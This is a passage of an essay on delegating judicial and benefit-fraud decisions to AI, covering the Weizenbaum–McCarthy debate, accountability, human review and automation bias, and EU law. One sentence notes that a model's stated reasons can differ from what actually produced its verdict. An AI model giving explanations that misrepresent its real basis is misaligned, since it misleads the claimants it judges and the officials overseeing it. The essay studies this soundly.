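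Premise 3 is harder to assess. ChatGPT changed its verdict on Justus in response to an argument. A claimant could also write to a model at any hour and get a reply to every point, which is more of a hearing than many agencies offer. However, a model may change its answer after reading a reason without understanding that reason in the strongest sense. Brian Cantwell Smith, on whom Chakravarti draws, would add that the model doesn't care whether it has misjudged the claimant.

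Chakravarti also thinks that an AI tool considers only how uncertain it is, while jurors consider what kind of uncertainty they have, such as whether they need more discussion or the evidence is too thin. This is less convincing, because the models in North Carolina explained exactly what the prosecution had failed to prove. The claim that they felt nothing about convicting a teenager is much harder to dispute.

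In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, the legal philosopher Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that a valid judicial decision has to rest on the right kind of reasons, and that even an AI system that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would reach them through correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. The second point is too strong as a claim about every AI system, since researchers have found models that use internal information about who acted deliberately when they assign blame. But a model's written reasons can differ from what produced its verdict, so a claimant who rebuts them may leave the verdict's actual basis unchallenged. Posner also counts this mismatch among the main obstacles to replacing judges.

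### What do judges know that we can't tell a computer?

This dispute is about fifty years old. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the chatbot ELIZA, described a debate in which John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. McCarthy answered "nothing", but Weizenbaum thought the question itself was obscene.

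Weizenbaum didn't deny that computers could make judicial decisions. He thought they might even get some right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in David Berry's *Judging Computation*, 2024). He explained in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976) that he saw no upper limit on a computer's intelligence, but that this intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs because a computer would necessarily learn about the world through different experiences from ours.

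In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), McCarthy offered the counterexample of people who are deaf and blind, who have very different experiences from most of us but come to see the world in surprisingly similar ways. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's second round* (1986), he wrote that he saw no limit to how well we might eventually understand humans and put that understanding into a program.

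McCarthy's counterexample shows that a person can understand others without sight or hearing, but it doesn't show that this is possible without living a human life. Deaf-blind people still get hungry, depend on others and can feel ashamed. Language models are a better test of McCarthy's view because they have no such life but have learned a great deal about shame from text. They can often predict what a frightened claimant will do with an official letter.

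Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's AI laboratory, proposed a more precise version of Weizenbaum's worry in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976). He expected an enormous cultural gulf between people and any intelligent computer, and noted that judges and psychiatrists need to share a lot of culture with the people they deal with. A computer would then be unsuitable for either job for technical rather than moral reasons. This objection belongs with the accuracy argument, and a model that had absorbed enough of our culture could overcome it. Weizenbaum's own objection would remain, because it concerns what a computer ought to do, regardless of what people can tell it.

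### Who answers for the verdict?

The accountability argument doesn't depend on what a machine understands:

1. When an institution condemns someone, a person must answer for it, by giving reasons, correcting mistakes and facing consequences for recklessness.
2. A machine can't answer for a verdict in this way.
3. If a machine decides, no person answers for the verdict either.
4. So a machine shouldn't decide.

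Juries are the obvious counterexample to premise 1. In England and the United States, jurors normally give no reasons and face no consequences for an honest mistake. Chakravarti quotes the legal historian James Whitman, who says unanimity lets twelve people "share the heavy moral responsibility for judgment". Defenders of the argument can reply that a jury is one part of a court, where a judge directs the jurors and a higher court can overturn a conviction. They can also point out that each juror has to live with the verdict.

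As for premise 2, a model can produce reasons and its developer can correct it, but nobody knows how to make a model face consequences in the relevant sense. If shutting it down punished anyone, it would be the company that owns it.

Most of the disagreement is over premise 3. In 1972, Weizenbaum wrote that "[N]o human is any longer responsible" for the machine's output, so there is nobody to challenge (quoted in Berry, *The Limits of Computation*, 2023). Kuipers thought we could refuse to let that happen. He wrote that until we know what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility, we must make it completely clear that a human is responsible for anything a machine does.

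An agency can pay compensation for its software's mistakes, as Michigan's eventually did, but being accountable for choosing a system is different from being accountable for a particular accusation. An official who approved the software's rules could explain them to Patti Jo Cahoo, but couldn't give her their own reasons for believing she lied, because they had never considered whether she did. An agency could solve this by requiring a named official to examine each case and adopt the finding as their own. That would satisfy the accountability argument rather than refute it, because the official would then be making the decision.

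A person may need to be responsible for a decision even when it comes down to a coin toss. When the arguments on each side are evenly balanced, Posner said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

### A machine that is never wrong

If a machine always identified people's intentions correctly, the accuracy argument would no longer apply. Such a machine could tell the second claimant, who typed 900 to get a larger payment, that they committed fraud. But if the claimant explained that they needed the money for a parent's medicine, the machine's perfect record wouldn't show that it could understand what that meant to them, or give them a person who is answerable for the accusation.

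Such a machine would still strengthen the case for delegation. An innocent claimant facing a penalty of thousands of euros has a strong reason to prefer it to a sympathetic official who gets one case in ten wrong. If human judges wrongly convict people whom the machine would clear, anyone who insists on human judges for the sake of respect has to justify those convictions. Joseph Fulda once argued that machines should never judge criminal cases, but in *Implications of a logical paradox for computer-dispensed justice reconsidered* he argues that, in the interests of justice, they should do so once they are ready.

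The respect and accountability arguments are strongest when a verdict condemns someone, and wrongly condemning a person is usually worse than wrongly clearing them. An agency could therefore let an accurate machine close cases in the claimant's favour and have a person decide every accusation. The agency would not need to answer to claimants for clearing them, but it would still have to answer to taxpayers for fraud the machine missed.

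### Deciding, recommending, checking and gathering evidence

Delegation can be full or partial. Suppose an agency has the file of a claimant who typed 900. Under full delegation, a machine finds fraud and sends the bill, and all three arguments apply in full.

If the machine only makes a recommendation, a caseworker sees "probable fraud" and then decides. This keeps a person involved who can listen and answer for the result, provided they make up their own mind. If they accept whatever appears on the screen, they take the blame for decisions the machine has in effect made.

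When a machine is used to check human decisions, the caseworker first records a finding and the reasons for it. The machine then looks for problems, such as an unread letter, a calculation based on averaged wages, or ten similar claimants whom the same caseworker cleared. Since the caseworker has already committed to a view, the machine can't anchor it. The machine could also use the caseworker's own past decisions as a standard, much as Kleinberg and colleagues' imitation of the judges did.

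If a machine that checks a caseworker's decisions can only send accusations back for a second look, its mistakes mostly cause delays. If it also flags people whom the caseworker cleared, it has started to recommend accusations.

Lastly, a machine can gather evidence. It could ask an employer for weekly wage figures, find the message in which the claimant asked a friend about the box, and give both to the caseworker. The respect and accountability arguments hardly apply to this role, but accuracy still matters, since the caseworker won't know what the machine failed to find. A search for "signs of dishonesty" will also tend to miss evidence of a mistake, so the agency should have the machine search just as thoroughly for that.

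The largest experiment with generative AI in courts tested a role close to this one. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges in 118 courts to three groups. The first got an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. The first group used JudgeGPT about four times as much as the second.

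A district with median exposure to trained judges resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and none of the researchers' measures of writing quality declined. The judges mostly asked JudgeGPT to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting, not to say who was guilty. A low appeal rate is reassuring but limited evidence of quality, because it excludes people who can't afford to appeal or don't know they can.

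### Whether reviewers correct the machine or defer to it

Many proposals for safe delegation rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. Lawyers often worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much. But the research on risk scores in American courts, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, mostly suggests the opposite.

In a laboratory study, people who saw an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. In another, the advice made people more accurate, but they still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates were no different from those of judges who didn't see them. The judges might have made most of the same decisions anyway, so the 70% doesn't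 measure deference.

Judges who override a recommendation don't necessarily improve on it. Virginia uses a risk score to recommend which offenders to divert from prison. Judges' departures from these recommendations were more lenient for people who were married or employed, and judges gave Black offenders longer sentences. The score's influence also declined over time. A study of 62 judges found that some outperformed an algorithm when they overrode it. These judges gave weight to violent charges and aggravating circumstances, whereas the less successful ones tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of pretrial misconduct.

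Forensic software seems to get a different reception. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024) reports that, according to public defenders, judges and jurors often accept its results uncritically. One defender described the attitude as "A machine did it. A machine doesn't have feelings." These lawyers represent one side and remember the cases in which they struggled to get a hearing, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Bail judges have met many defendants and have opinions about them, while hardly any jurors have an opinion about how to separate the DNA of three people in one sample.

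If that explanation is right, deference depends on whether the reviewer has an independent basis for disagreeing. A caseworker who receives a fraud score and no evidence about the claimant's state of mind is more like the juror than the bail judge. Giving that caseworker the power to override the score won't help much unless the agency also gives them the claimant's explanation and time to read it.

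Interface design may matter too. Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, disclosed that he had asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as landscaping under an insurance policy. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, use this case and a later one to argue that interface design shapes how judges use such answers. An agency could, for instance, have caseworkers record their own view before they see a recommendation. It could also include some recommendations it knows to be wrong and count how many the caseworkers catch.

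### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits organisations from using automated means alone to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on someone. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. These rights resemble what the respect argument requires. A separate directive sets a similar rule for the police and criminal courts.

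An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software suggests. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored her ability to repay. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision, but the court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud score that caseworkers almost always follow may count as the decision, even though a caseworker signs the letter. In February 2025, in a case about the credit scorer Dun & Bradstreet, the court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how such a system actually used their data.

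The EU's AI Act goes further and, since February 2025, has banned the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on their personality traits. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. So a program that rated people as likely criminals from their nationality, debts and type of car would be illegal, but one that helped an investigator compare a suspect's payslips with a suspicious claim probably wouldn't be. The word "solely" leaves room for many systems between these two, because a developer can add a few relevant facts to what is mostly a profile.

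The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, an employer may not use cameras to detect from staff's faces who is angry. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system also includes systems that infer intentions, but only from biometric data such as faces and voices. The European Commission reads the ban as limited to biometric data too, and under that reading it doesn't cover a program that infers a claimant's intentions from letters and forms. The ban also doesn't apply to benefit offices' dealings with claimants, because it covers only work and education.

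Such systems instead fall mostly under the Act's rules for high-risk AI. These cover systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, that police use to assess the reliability of evidence, and that courts use to research facts and law or apply the law to a case. Whoever uses a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it, and its design must help them recognise automation bias and override the output. The Act's preamble says that AI may support judges but shouldn't replace them.

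Those rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an EU amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). They will now apply to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses from 2 December 2027 (AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). These uses include employment, education and access to essential services (Heuking, 2026). Until then, a European agency that gives its caseworkers a model's recommendation has to comply with Article 22 and the bans, but not with the AI Act's requirement that those caseworkers be equipped to disagree with it.
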